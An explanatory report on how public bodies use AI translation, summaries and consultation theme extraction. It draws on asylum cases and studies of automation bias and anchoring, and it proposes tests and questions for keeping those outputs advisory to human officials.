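# Keeping AI translations and summaries advisory in public institutions

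## What these tools do in public bodies and what "advisory" means

Officials in public bodies cannot readily use much of the text they receive, because it is in a language they do not read, is too long for the time they have, or is spread over thousands of letters. Governments now process some of this text with artificial intelligence, which translates documents, summarizes case files and identifies the arguments people make in public consultations. Officials usually receive the results with an assurance that the software only assists them and that a person still decides.

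That assurance can be false. An *advisory output* is a machine-made text that the responsible official can check, reject and do without when reaching and justifying a decision. A text labelled as guidance only can still determine the decision if nobody involved reads anything else.

### Three kinds of output

Canada's federal government, which works in English and French, has its own translation tool, GCtranslate. By 30 June 2026, staff in 69 federal organisations could use it, and it had translated about 380 million words, according to the Government of Canada's *Data and facts for fiscal year 2025–2026*. Developers trained it on texts from the Translation Bureau, the government's professional translation service, according to the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026). Departments are to use it by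 default for routine internal translation. The Government of Canada's *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate* requires them to have a professional translator review any high-impact translation, such as a text for the public or for a minister.

The UK Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a tool that gives asylum decision-makers a short AI summary of the applicant's interview transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more.

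*Argument extraction* means using software to identify the points people make in many texts and record which text makes which point. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) built Consult to do this with free-text answers to government consultations. The tool produces a list of themes (*theme generation*), then assigns themes from the list to each response (*theme mapping*). For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, the list might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper", which are examples from *Consult*, DSIT's public record of how the tool works.

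Such uses are becoming ordinary office work. *State use of AI to retain human oversight* (Law Society Gazette, 2025) reports that Irish guidelines of May 2025 let public employees use AI to summarise reports and translate text. One reason for using these tools is cost. The UK government runs around 500 public consultations a year and spends an estimated £20 million on processing the responses, according to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, an archived government page. Another reason is backlogs. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by the UK's chief inspector of borders and immigration, reports an internal target of bringing asylum cases in progress below 50,000. Where the motive is cost or delay, much of the saving comes from officials reading less, which is also what creates the risk.

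Another reason to use machine translation is to give people access across languages, because many texts would otherwise not be translated at all. The European Commission offers automatic translation of its web pages for this reason, to give readers "a basic idea of the content". Its *Use of machine translation on Europa* tells readers not to use the tool for EU legislation, which already exists in 24 *authentic versions*, the language versions that have legal force.

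### How a language model produces them

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers adjust it using very large amounts of writing until it is good at predicting the next word or piece of a word. It takes the user's text, computes a likely next piece, adds it and repeats until the text is complete. If the user supplies a letter in Arabic and an instruction to translate it, the likely continuation is a letter in English, while a transcript with an instruction to condense it is likely to be followed by text like the summaries people write. Argument extraction chains several such requests. In Consult, the model receives batches of responses and returns topics for each batch. Further requests merge and reword the topics into one list, and a last round compares each response with that list.

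The *source text* (the original document, transcript or response) influences every word of the output, which is why the result is often good. But the basic procedure has no separate step to check the finished text against the source. Fluency comes from the model's training on well-formed writing, so it is not evidence of faithfulness, and a reader who has only the output cannot tell whether it is faithful.

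Every summary leaves things out. A model keeps what summaries of that type usually include, but a particular case may depend on a date or an aside that they usually omit. Models can also add text. A witness letter that reached a British immigration tribunal in 2026 ended with a chatbot's offer of further help, which the witness had not written.

Distortion is the most familiar problem in translation. TRT World's *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases*, a 2023 wire story, gave examples from asylum files in which translation tools turned names into months of the year, gave wrong time frames and mixed up pronouns. Researchers quoted in the story attributed part of the problem to training material, which is abundant in English and scarce in many other languages. Systems have improved a good deal since. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder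 Deliberation* (2026) acknowledges this but warns that transcription and translation tools routinely make mistakes, often ones that change the meaning of a sentence.

Argument extraction software can make similar errors, such as attaching a theme to a response that never raised it or merging two different objections under one heading. Leaving a theme off the list does more damage than mislabelling a single response, because the mapping step can only assign themes on the list. Unless a person notices and adds the missing theme, every response that raised it will appear not to have done so.

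### From source text to file

The tribunal letter shows how an AI translation can reach a judge. In *AA v SOSHD*, the barrister Lee (2026) set out the relevant parts of the decision of 5 October 2026 on a man's appeal against the refusal of his protection claim. A witness known as YR wrote a letter in Arabic supporting the appellant, translated it into English with ChatGPT, and asked his daughter to compare the two versions. The appellant's solicitors filed the English text. Judge Williams had noticed an odd sentence at the end, beginning "If you would like it adapted to a formal affidavit format". When the judge asked at the hearing how the letter had been produced, YR said that he had written it with someone's help and that his daughter had translated it. He mentioned ChatGPT only when the judge asked directly about AI.

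People had several chances to intervene. YR could have stated on the letter how he made the translation. His daughter checked the output against the source, which was the only such check before the hearing. The solicitors could have read to the last line, asked their witness about it and commissioned a professional translation; the judge thought it unfortunate that the tribunal made the discovery instead. The judge questioned YR in person. The representative opposing the appeal could have argued that a machine translation deserved less weight, but chose not to because a person had been involved in it.

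The file now contains the letter's *provenance*, which is a record of a text's source, the tool and version that produced it, and who checked it, although the passages Lee quotes don't give the version of ChatGPT. The provenance was recorded by luck, because if someone had deleted the stray sentence, the file would probably have shown a translation by the witness's daughter, and a judge on a further appeal would have had no reason to doubt it.

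Inside a public body, a text often passes through more steps, with the output of one becoming the source text of the next. Hertfordshire Constabulary, an English police force, trialled an AI tool that transcribed calls and created summaries and draft reports. The force has since stopped using it. An officer who checked such a report against the transcript would have found that they agreed even where the transcript was wrong, and only the recording could have revealed the error. Translations are harder still to check, because the person who needs the check typically reads only one of the two languages. This is one reason many legal systems still require certified human translations, for which, as *AI Literacy for Legal Translation* (2026) points out, a professional takes responsibility.

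### Formal status and practical authority

An output's formal status is what the rules permit officials to do with it. Public bodies readily define that status, mostly by saying what a tool does not do or may not be used for. HMI Probation, which inspects probation services in England and Wales, does not allow generative AI to be the "sole or primary mechanism" for professional judgements in assessing a case. Parks Canada, in *Discover GCtranslate* (2026), tells staff that the tool does not replace professional judgement or the expertise of trained translators. DSIT states in its record for Consult that "the tool makes no decisions".

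*Practical authority* is the influence an output has on a decision, whatever its formal status. An output's influence and formal status can differ without anyone breaking a rule. Consult makes no decisions, but Computer Weekly reported that the UK government plans to use it on major consultations without officials reviewing every response individually. Officials will always review the themes and how the tool sorts responses into them, but if no official opens a response, the department knows only the labels the tool gave it.

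A similar gap can exist for a single official. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* describes a freedom of information request about the German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger. His ministry replied that he had not used AI chatbots in his role as minister, but Wildberger had told *Die Zeit* that he often spent one or two hours a day with them to structure his thoughts. Both statements may be accurate, since the ministry's answer concerned official use. But unofficial use can also influence a minister's thinking.

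Lawyers have raised the same concern about summaries. In an opinion for the Open Rights Group, which campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, three barristers objected that the Home Office's tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider", whereas an index would only have organised the existing evidence. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* reports their reasoning that a fact missing from the new text may also be missing from the decision. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Norris (2026) said that decision-makers must read all the evidence before they decide a claim. If they do, the objection is much weaker, but it still has some force.

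Some of it survives because of two habits of mind. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person accepts a wrong output and disregards contrary evidence, and errors of omission, in which a person doesn't look for a problem because the system flagged none. *Anchoring* is the influence of a first answer on later judgement, and it can affect even someone who does check. An official who reads the summary and then the whole transcript may still focus on the points the summary highlighted.

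The usual official answer to such worries is a *human in the loop*, meaning that a person reviews or approves an output before it takes effect. The phrase covers very different amounts of work, from comparing every line with the source to clicking "approve" on a text in a language the reviewer cannot read. The New Zealand Government, in *Accountability, responsibility and GenAI*, uses it to mean human oversight throughout the use of the tool. The Home Office uses it to mean that decision-makers cannot decide a claim with the tool alone.

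### A working test

Since neither the disclaimer nor the presence of a reviewer settles whether an output is advisory, the test has to look at the position of the official who answers for the decision. An output is advisory if that official

1. can reach and understand the source text, or has an independent check of the output against it;
2. can reject the output without penalty; and
3. can justify the decision without it.

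The first condition requires that the official can understand the original as well as open it. An official who reads only English cannot check the output against a linked Pashto original, so someone who reads both languages and did not produce the output must check it for her. Running the text through the same software again would not be an independent check.

The penalty in the second condition is more often lost time than a reprimand. Tuckett found that asylum managers pursued productivity through operational targets with little or no equivalent emphasis on quality, and that the core decision-making units had missed their quality targets for over two years. Those findings concern asylum casework as a whole, but they also matter for summaries. An official who sets a summary aside and starts again from the transcript finishes fewer cases that week. If her manager counts only cases, she is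 only nominally free to reject the summary.

A reviewer can test the third condition by removing the output from the file and rereading the reasons for the decision. If the source text and other evidence still support every reason, the output was an aid. If a reason no longer holds, the output was part of the basis for the decision and needs the same scrutiny as any other evidence.

In one scenario from the New Zealand guidance, the AI summary stays advisory. An official uses AI to condense a long public document for a government website, with a link to the original. She tells her manager, asks a colleague to review the summary, and publishes it only after checking that it is accurate and that no key context is missing. She can read the source, and her decision about what to publish rests on it. If the summary is poor, she can write her own or publish the link alone. The scenario is invented,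 has low stakes, and assumes that she has time for the checks. Some readers of the website will never follow the link, which is a reason to check the summary before publication.

In 2020, Uma Mirkhail, a crisis translator for Afghan languages, came across a failed US asylum case, according to Boing Boing's *ai translation puts asylum seekers in jeopardy* (2023). A Pashto-speaking woman had said in her interviews that she went through an event alone, but her written application seemed to mention other people. A judge denied her claim because the accounts did not match. Mirkhail went over the documents and found that an automated translation tool had changed "I" to "we", as Techdirt recounts in *How Refugee Applications Are Being Lost In (Machine) Translation*. Both sites repeat a story from the magazine *Rest of World* that relies on Mirkhail's own account.

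On that account, the error was exposed only after the denial, when the English was compared with the Pashto text. A judge who distrusted the English would have had to stop and obtain another translation to have anything else to rely on. The stated reason for the refusal fails the striking-out exercise completely, because the discrepancy existed only in the machine's English. The tool was older than today's language models, and a current one might well get the pronoun right. That would have spared this applicant, but the judge would still have been relying on a text that nobody had checked. The court could have asked an interpreter to read the disputed sentence in the original before treating the mismatch as a reason to disbelieve her.

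## Why reviewers defer to the text a machine gives them

The judge in the Pashto case had only the machine's English translation. But reviewers also defer to machine-made text when the source text is on the same screen, in a language they read well. Survey researchers knew a version of this problem before language models existed. In dependent verification, one person codes a survey answer and a second person, who can see that code, checks it and may let a wrong code stand. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) drew on that work in *Bias in the Loop* to explain that people reviewing AI suggestions save mental effort, rely on shortcuts, trust sources they like, and assume that a system's answers follow some logic.

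Officials defer to machine translations, summaries and theme labels for four common reasons. They read the output instead of the source, the output anchors their judgement, they mistake its fluency for accuracy, or they find that correcting it takes more effort than accepting it. Several of these can affect the same official at once, but each has its own visible sign, and a manager who knows the signs is more likely to work out what is going wrong.

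### Reading the output instead of the source

An official opens an asylum claim and finds a 50-page transcript with a short summary. She starts with the summary because it is quicker to read and seems to cover what she needs. If nothing in it puzzles her, she has little reason to open the transcript, and a missing fact will not puzzle her because nothing in the summary shows that it was left out. She then reasons from the summary without ever having decided to trust the software.

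The evidence that people read less when they have a summary comes mostly from outside government. *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter et al., 2024) cites Microsoft research in which employees using the Copilot assistant read 11% fewer individual emails. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal et al., 2026) cites research in which search engine users who saw an AI summary were less likely to click on the links that followed. Neither result shows harm, since many emails and links are not worth opening, but an asylum decision may depend on any line of the transcript.

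The time officials spend on a case can show whether they rely on summaries instead of reading the transcripts. A 50-page transcript might hold 15,000 words, which take about an hour to read at an ordinary pace. If officials regularly finish whole cases in 40 minutes, they are not reading the transcripts. A log showing that someone opened the file is weak evidence that they read it, because people can open a document and never scroll. If the written reasons in fifty decisions never mention a fact that appears only in the transcript, the summaries have probably replaced the transcripts. A very good summary could explain the omission in one case, but this is unlikely to happen in all fifty.

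### Starting from the machine's answer

To see how anchoring works, suppose an official has to decide which themes a consultation response raises. Without a suggestion, she reads the response and asks herself what the writer means. With a suggested theme on the screen, she asks the easier question of whether that theme could fit. Several themes could fit an ambiguous response, so she tends to accept a plausible suggestion and may never think of a theme she would have found on her own.

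Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this tendency to defer in an experiment with 350 annotators and 7,000 annotations. The annotators were crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks online, and their work closely resembled theme mapping. In the main part of the experiment, they read 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and chose which of 20 labels applied, such as "not wanting to get the virus". Five people worked on each excerpt. Some annotators had no help, while others saw labels from GPT-4, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, in one of three forms: a line of suggested labels, the same line attributed to AI, or answers already highlighted on the form.

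Schroeder and colleagues then calculated what share of GPT-4's labels the annotators had also chosen, using stricter and looser definitions of a group choice.

| Annotators (of five) who chose the label | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

Telling annotators that the tags came from AI did not stop them from deferring to those tags, since the overlap at the usual threshold of three was above 80% in all three forms. Annotators were unanimous most often when the answers were highlighted in advance.

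GPT-4's suggested labels did not save time. Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on an excerpt without the labels and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although an extra question about how helpful the labels were may account for the difference. With the labels, annotators felt more confident and reported a better understanding of the community whose conversations they were reading, but their answers to comprehension checks did not change significantly. The checks were basic and could have missed a subtler gain or loss, but a reviewer's confidence is still a poor measure of how well she has reviewed.

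The shift was large enough to change what an analyst would conclude. Annotators without help attached the label "basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 excerpts, making it the rarest of the personal reasons for getting vaccinated. Annotators who saw suggestions attached it to 19, and it tied for second most common. A health department could plan a different campaign because of that difference, and the risk is greater where officials treat theme counts as votes.

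The same shift improved the model's apparent performance. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 using the *F1 score*, which runs from 0 to 1 and is the harmonic mean of *precision* (the share of the model's labels that are right) and *recall* (the share of the right labels that it found). GPT-4 averaged 0.47 when they used the unaided annotators' choices as the right answers, and 0.79 when they used the choices of annotators who had seen GPT-4's labels. GPT-4's labels were the same in both calculations. A government department that tests its own tool against the choices of reviewers who have seen the tool's output will get a similarly inflated score.

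GPT-4 may often have been right, and the annotators may have learned from it. The experiment cannot rule this out, because the task was deliberately subjective and had no independent answer key. But it does show that the annotators' answers depended heavily on whether they saw the machine's answer first. Either way, a department that wants to know what the public said cannot tell how much of the result comes from the public and how much from the model.

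An earlier and much smaller study found the same tendency among specialists. Choi and colleagues recruited four experts in international policy to analyse interviews about AI policy in India. In the first stage, equivalent to theme generation, two experts worked from GPT-4's list of 22 topics and two worked without it. The experts with the list mostly grouped or removed its topics and ended up with a joint list of 12, while those without it produced 27. All four then agreed on a final list of 20 topics, five of which were entirely absent from GPT-4's list. One of the five was policing and surveillance, which the experts defended adamantly even though it took up little of the interviews. Another, civil society advocacy, accounted for 16% of the topic coverage in the first set of transcripts.

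In the second stage, each expert assigned topics to one transcript with the model's suggestions and to another without them. Choi and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts the matches two people would reach by chance. Average agreement with the model rose from 43.9% without suggestions to 71.5% with them, and it rose for all four experts. Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts also got faster, going from 96 to 225 words a minute, though this average excludes one expert who was interrupted. The experts may have gained speed because their transcripts were longer. An expert can skim a long transcript when each paragraph already has topics attached, whereas a short excerpt leaves little to skim.

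Working faster does not always mean more anchoring, though. One of Choi's experts went from 87 to 330 words a minute, while their agreement with the model barely changed, from 60% to 62%. Even this comparison is rough, because the two transcripts were different. With only four participants, the gap between 12 topics and 27 could also partly reflect who was on which team.

Reviewers who have seen the machine's output agree with it far more often than people who did the same work without it, and they rarely add anything it lacks. This difference is the sign of anchoring, and nobody can see it in a single review. Agreement between two reviewers is no reassurance if both started from the same suggestion, because seeing it makes them more likely to agree with each other as well as with the machine.

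### When a summary leans one way

A summary can anchor its reader through tone and emphasis as well as facts. An applicant might describe threats that made her afraid to leave the house, and a summary might record only that she "reported some threats". The summary is true, but the reader starts the transcript expecting a weaker claim.

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, estimated how often this kind of change happens. They had four models summarise 1,000 media interviews and 1,000 product reviews, then used another model to classify each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The classification changed between source and summary in 21.86% of cases. For the interviews, which are closer to a case file, the rate was between 22% and 26%. Nearly all of those changes were to or from neutral,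 not between positive and negative. The models were small or old even in 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current tools. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, compared 27 models and found that their news summaries often contained more framing (selective emphasis and omission) than summaries written by people.

Both studies measured texts, and neither tested whether readers changed their minds. Wang and colleagues did, using AI summaries of Amazon customer reviews and 278 American adults. Participants judged a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags that a friend supposedly wanted. They gave their opinion of each product three times: after the seller's description, after either the AI summary or some customer reviews, and after whichever of the two was left. The researchers reversed the tone of existing summaries but kept their structure, so that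 fast autofocus became slow autofocus.

Participants' opinions moved toward the summary, and negative summaries moved them more than positive ones. Order mattered most, because a summary had more influence when participants saw it before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, yet the summaries sometimes affected their judgement more. Officials are therefore unlikely to give a reliable answer when asked whether a summary influences them.

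Some of the findings are encouraging. When the summary conflicted with the reviews, participants sided with the reviews, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Reading the reviews could also displace a first impression from the summary. If the same holds for case files, an official who actually reads the transcript can at least partly recover from a misleading summary.

The experiment is an imprecise test of framing, however, because reversing the tone also reversed the factual claims. Anyone who read that a camera's autofocus is slow would think less of the camera, whatever the tone. Wang and colleagues cite research on social media discussions that is closer to the problem consultation teams face. Readers of AI summaries mistook polarised discussions for balanced ones, and showing readers the percentage of commenters who agreed made them conform more to the majority view.

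### Taking fluent text for accurate text

A person's clumsy prose is often a sign of haste or poor knowledge of the subject, so readers quickly judge the care behind a text by how well it is written. This fails with language models, which write fluently whether or not they are right. A smooth translation has no awkward phrases to make a reviewer stop and check the original, and because she understands every sentence easily, she can easily come to believe what it says.

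The evidence for this is less direct than the evidence for anchoring, because the experiments described here did not vary a text's fluency while holding its accuracy constant. Beck and colleagues do offer a comparison between errors that are easy to see and errors that are hard to see. They gave 2,784 crowdworkers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a value supposedly extracted by AI, and asked whether the value was correct. The researchers had written the values themselves and planted several kinds of error.

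Participants caught 82% of spelling-type errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of errors in which the value was a real figure from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of errors that they could spot only by understanding the rules for counting emissions. They spent about as long on wrong values (54 seconds) as on correct ones (55 seconds).

A fluent model makes few errors that look like slips. Its remaining errors are more likely to be well-formed sentences with the wrong meaning, which a reviewer can detect only by going back to the source or by knowing the subject. The comparison is an analogy, since the participants were checking numbers rather than prose, but it fits the British tribunal case, where a stray sentence alerted Judge Williams. A mistranslation in ordinary English would not have alerted the judge in this way.

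Managers can look for this problem in the corrections reviewers make. If reviewers change spelling, word choice and layout but almost never a date, a negation or who did what to whom, they are probably editing the text for style rather than comparing it with the source. A translation with thirty tracked changes can look thoroughly reviewed even if the reviewer never opened the original.

### Paying more to correct than to accept

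Accepting an output usually takes one click, while rejecting it means finding the relevant passage, working out what the output should have said, typing that in and perhaps explaining the change to someone. Reviewers learn how much more work rejection takes after a few items. They may still correct an output when they are sure it is wrong, but when they only suspect an error, the extra work can lead even diligent reviewers acting in good faith to accept the output.

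Beck and colleagues randomly assigned half their participants to mark wrong values as wrong, and the other half to also enter the right values. Participants who had to enter the right values made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong values.

Their overall accuracy was still 68%, against 66% for participants who only had to mark errors, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and time on the task. Accuracy did not fall because the extra work discouraged people from objecting to correct values as well as wrong ones.

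For a public body, questioning correct text and accepting wrong text rarely do equal harm. An official who queries a correct date in a summary loses a few minutes, but if she accepts a wrong one, an applicant may lose his claim. A review arrangement can therefore become more dangerous while its average accuracy stays the same, if officials question fewer correct details but accept more wrong ones.

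Half the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, but the offer had no meaningful effect on any measure of performance. The bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach. Beck and colleagues also think participants may already have been doing their best, and a bonus could not give them knowledge of emissions accounting that they lacked.

Early experience of errors made no difference either. Participants whose first three values were all wrong treated the remaining seven in much the same way as those whose first three were all right. This suggests that showing staff a few bad outputs during training may not keep them alert, although ten items in one sitting cannot show what happens after months of use.

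In an office, the time and effort needed to correct a text affect who corrects it and when. Corrections fall on busy days and after someone adds a compulsory explanation box to the form, or they come almost entirely from two or three staff members who are willing to miss their targets. Beck and colleagues cite research in which anchoring grew stronger when people had less time to decide, so a heavy workload can make errors harder both to notice and to act on.

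### Evidence against general deference

Some of the best-known experiments on public-sector decisions found no general tendency to defer to machines. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Automation bias would have led participants to follow the algorithm more readily than the expert, but they did not.

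In a second experiment, the researchers repeated the test and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow the advice when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this *selective adherence*, which means following advice when it matches what one already tends to believe. They later ran a similar experiment with Dutch civil servants and again found no automation bias, but they also found no selective adherence. They suggested that a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the Netherlands had made the civil servants more careful.

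These results seem to contradict the labelling experiments because the studies made different comparisons. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared advice from a machine with the same advice from a human expert. Schroeder and colleagues compared a machine's suggestion with no suggestion at all. People may well trust a machine no more than a colleague, and still reach a different conclusion than they would have alone because they saw an answer before forming their own. The second comparison matters more for an official with an AI summary, since the usual alternative is the transcript, not an expert's summary.

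One tool can give every reviewer in a department suggestions with the same bias, whereas a hundred colleagues would make different mistakes. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who corrected automatic labels made more systematic errors than people who worked unaided, whose errors were closer to random. Unlike random errors, which partly cancel out in a count of consultation themes, systematic errors skew the count.

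Police officers are similarly selective. *‘Just like I thought’* describes an experiment in which Dutch officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these agreed with their own professional judgement, and explanations of the recommendations had no effect on their trust. Officers who work this way can catch a recommendation that seems wrong to them, but a sound recommendation will not correct an officer whose own judgement is biased.

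Selective adherence could bias the review of case summaries. An official who suspects that an applicant is lying will find a summary that reports an inconsistency persuasive, and may examine a favourable summary much more closely. If so, the errors that officials miss will mostly be those that confirm their suspicions. To detect this, an institution would have to compare how often officials correct outputs that favour applicants with how often they correct outputs that count against them, because the overall rate of correction would not show the difference.

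Participants' performance also varied with their attitudes to AI, which Beck and colleagues had measured for about 1,200 of them a week before the task. The more sceptical participants detected more of the wrong values and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct values. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. The researchers measured these attitudes but didn't try to change them, so making an enthusiastic official more sceptical might not make her a better reviewer. Outright distrust also has drawbacks. In other research that they cite, people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes avoided it even when it outperformed humans.

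### From crowdworkers to trained officials

Most of the large samples here consist of crowdworkers, who have no professional duty to the people in the texts and face no appeal if they get something wrong. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that such workers may be especially easy to influence, and that specialists or people with a connection to the community might resist more. Expertise should help most with the kinds of errors that crowdworkers missed most often. An accountant who knows the emissions rules would surely catch more than 31% of the errors that depend on them, and an experienced asylum official may notice that a summary has confused two towns.

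Experts are also drawn towards the first answer they see. The four policy experts moved towards the model by nearly 28 percentage points. Choi and colleagues also cite a study in which judges' sentences shifted towards information they had received at the start, and another in which law enforcement agents kept to a mapping algorithm's first output even after researchers repeatedly encouraged them to consider alternatives. The Dutch police officers are a counterexample, but they were judging recommendations in a field where they already had strong intuitions. An official reading about an unfamiliar country, or coding responses on a new policy, has much less to check the output against.

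Working conditions could make officials better or worse reviewers than crowdworkers. Officials have training, colleagues to consult and a professional reputation to protect. But they also review for months rather than half an hour, often under targets that reward finished cases. Beck and colleagues saw signs that their participants took the task seriously, including messages from some who said they cared about it. The researchers also warn that ten tables may have been too few to show the effects of fatigue.

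The kind of text matters as much as the kind of reader. These experiments used conversation excerpts, policy interviews, emissions tables, product reviews and predictions about teachers. The labelling results transfer most easily to consultation analysis, where officials do nearly the same task. They transfer less easily to case summaries, and least of all to translation, because a reviewer who cannot read the source language cannot form her own judgement for the output to anchor. In every setting, the direction of the effect is more likely to hold than its size. To measure how far its own staff shift towards an output, a department needs a comparison group who have not seen it.

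## Deciding which uses can remain advisory

Deferring to AI software does little harm if the worst result is a misspelt name in an internal note, but deferring to the same software can do great harm if the result is a refused asylum claim. A public body should therefore approve each use of a tool separately, before staff start using it.

In a footnote to Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, the three barristers who criticised the Home Office's tools accept that an AI summary of long correspondence could be very useful to a judge preparing for a hearing. Much of the correspondence will be marginal, and the parties' lawyers can correct any misunderstanding at the hearing, whereas an official reading a summary of an asylum interview has nobody there to correct her.

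*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) suggests matching the amount of human oversight to the risk. People would monitor low-risk systems and step in when something looked wrong, but would take an active part in higher-risk decisions. This is a sensible start, but risk alone is too coarse a guide for translations and summaries, because adding a reviewer for high-risk uses doesn't help if that reviewer can't read the source language.

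### Four questions for each proposed use

1. What happens, and to whom, if the output is wrong?
2. Can the person making the decision read the source text?
3. Would anyone notice an error?
4. Can anyone undo the result?

The answer to the first question should describe the worst realistic mistake, since an average one may be trivial. A *critical error* is an error or omission that could change a decision or a person's rights. If the output could not contain one, staff can use the tool with a quick read-through, and the other three questions hardly matter.

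If the official cannot read the source language or does not have time to compare the output with the source, someone else must do it.

To answer the third question, it helps to name who would notice an error and what they would see. An official can notice a wrong date of birth because it conflicts with the application form, but if a translation or summary leaves out a threat, there is no such conflict to notice. The person the text is about is often best placed to spot a mistake, if someone shows them the text. If nobody would notice an error during ordinary work, officials have to compare every output with its source.

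Whether a mistake can be corrected depends on what happens in practice as well as what the rules allow. An appeal does little for someone who has lost their home while waiting for it, or who doesn't know that a summary left something out. Where mistakes are easy to reverse, a public body can check a sample of outputs and correct problems as they emerge. Otherwise, it has to check outputs before they affect anything.

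A public body should reject a use if a critical error is possible and nobody can check the output before it takes effect. It should also reject a use if a proper check would take as long as working without the tool, because managers who were promised savings will be tempted to shorten the check to achieve them.

### Applying the questions

Suppose a team wants AI to draft the note of its weekly meeting. A mistake in the note may lead a colleague to do the wrong task. The people who attended will probably notice the mistake if they see the note within a day or two, while they still remember the meeting, and the chair can then send a corrected version. This use is fine as long as the chair checks the decisions and action points. A disciplinary hearing is different because the note may become evidence against someone months later, when memories have faded.

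A benefits office wants two-line summaries of letters from claimants. One claimant writes that her adult son moved out in March and came back in May, and the summary mentions only that he moved out. An official who relies on it could set the wrong payment. The letter is two pages of English, so the official can read it herself, and the summary saves her very little time. If the letter were in Polish, someone who reads Polish would have to check the translation before the official changed the payment.

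The claimant will notice if her payment falls, but she may not know why. She is less likely to notice an overpayment, which can still hurt her because the office may later demand the money back. The office can repay an underpayment, but it may not be able to reverse an eviction that followed. AI can therefore sort the letters by subject and urgency, but an official should read the letter itself before changing anyone's payment.

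In an asylum claim, an error could contribute to sending someone back to persecution. The decision-maker can read the English transcript, although it may contain an interpreter's mistakes. The Home Office usually records interviews and keeps the audio, so someone who speaks the applicant's language can check a disputed passage. An omission from the summary is hard to notice, and the applicant, who would recognise it, does not see the summary. Applicants can appeal against a refusal, but an appeal may come too late if the applicant has already left the country.

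A summary can remain advisory here only if the official also reads the whole transcript. The barristers suggest a safer tool, which would label the transcript to show, for example, which paragraphs mention torture. Such an index can also miss a passage, but the official using it reads the applicant's own words rather than a summary.

Suppose a department consults on closing rural bus routes and receives 20,000 responses, 60 of which mention patients who take one route to dialysis. If the tool files these responses under "inconvenience", the minister may never hear about the patients. Officials can read any single response but not all of them, and respondents cannot see how the tool labelled their answers. The department can easily rerun the analysis before the minister decides, but restoring a route is much harder once the operator has sold the buses.

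A random sample is not enough to catch this. A sample of 500 responses would contain one or two of the 60 on average, and would miss all of them more than one time in five. Officials should also read the responses that the tool could not classify and those from organisations representing the people affected, such as patient groups. Before telling the minister that nobody raised a particular concern, they should search the original responses for it.

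| Use | Permitted | Required check | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal meeting | Drafting the note | The chair checks decisions and actions, and participants can correct the note | Using the draft as the only record of a disciplinary hearing |
| Benefits letter | Sorting letters by subject and urgency | An official reads the letter, or a competent reader checks its translation, before any change in payment | Changing a payment on the summary alone |
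| Asylum interview | Indexing the transcript, or summarising it with references to the transcript | The official reads the full transcript before deciding | Replacing the transcript with a summary, or having the tool rate the applicant's credibility |
| Consultation | Grouping responses and estimating how common each theme is | Officials read a sample, the unplaced responses and those from affected groups | Treating theme counts as votes, or reporting that nobody raised a point without searching the responses |

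### When EU law treats an output as a decision

A use that passes these four questions may still be unlawful. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. An advisory output seems to fall outside the article, because an official makes the decision.

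The Court of Justice of the European Union made this less certain in its December 2023 judgment in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA how it had reached her score. It replied in general terms and argued that it only supplied information, while its customers made the decisions.

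The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court also worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The customer could not use the rules on automated decisions to get an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

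The judgment concerned a score, and whether it extends to a summary is open to argument. The argument for extending it starts with the Court's refusal to treat a step as harmless just because it is called preparatory. Article 22 covers automated processing in general, so producing text instead of a number does not by itself exempt software. An official who reads only the summary of an interview relies on it at least as heavily as a bank relies on a credit score. If the summary leaves out why an applicant fears persecution, the omission may decide the claim before the official begins to consider it.

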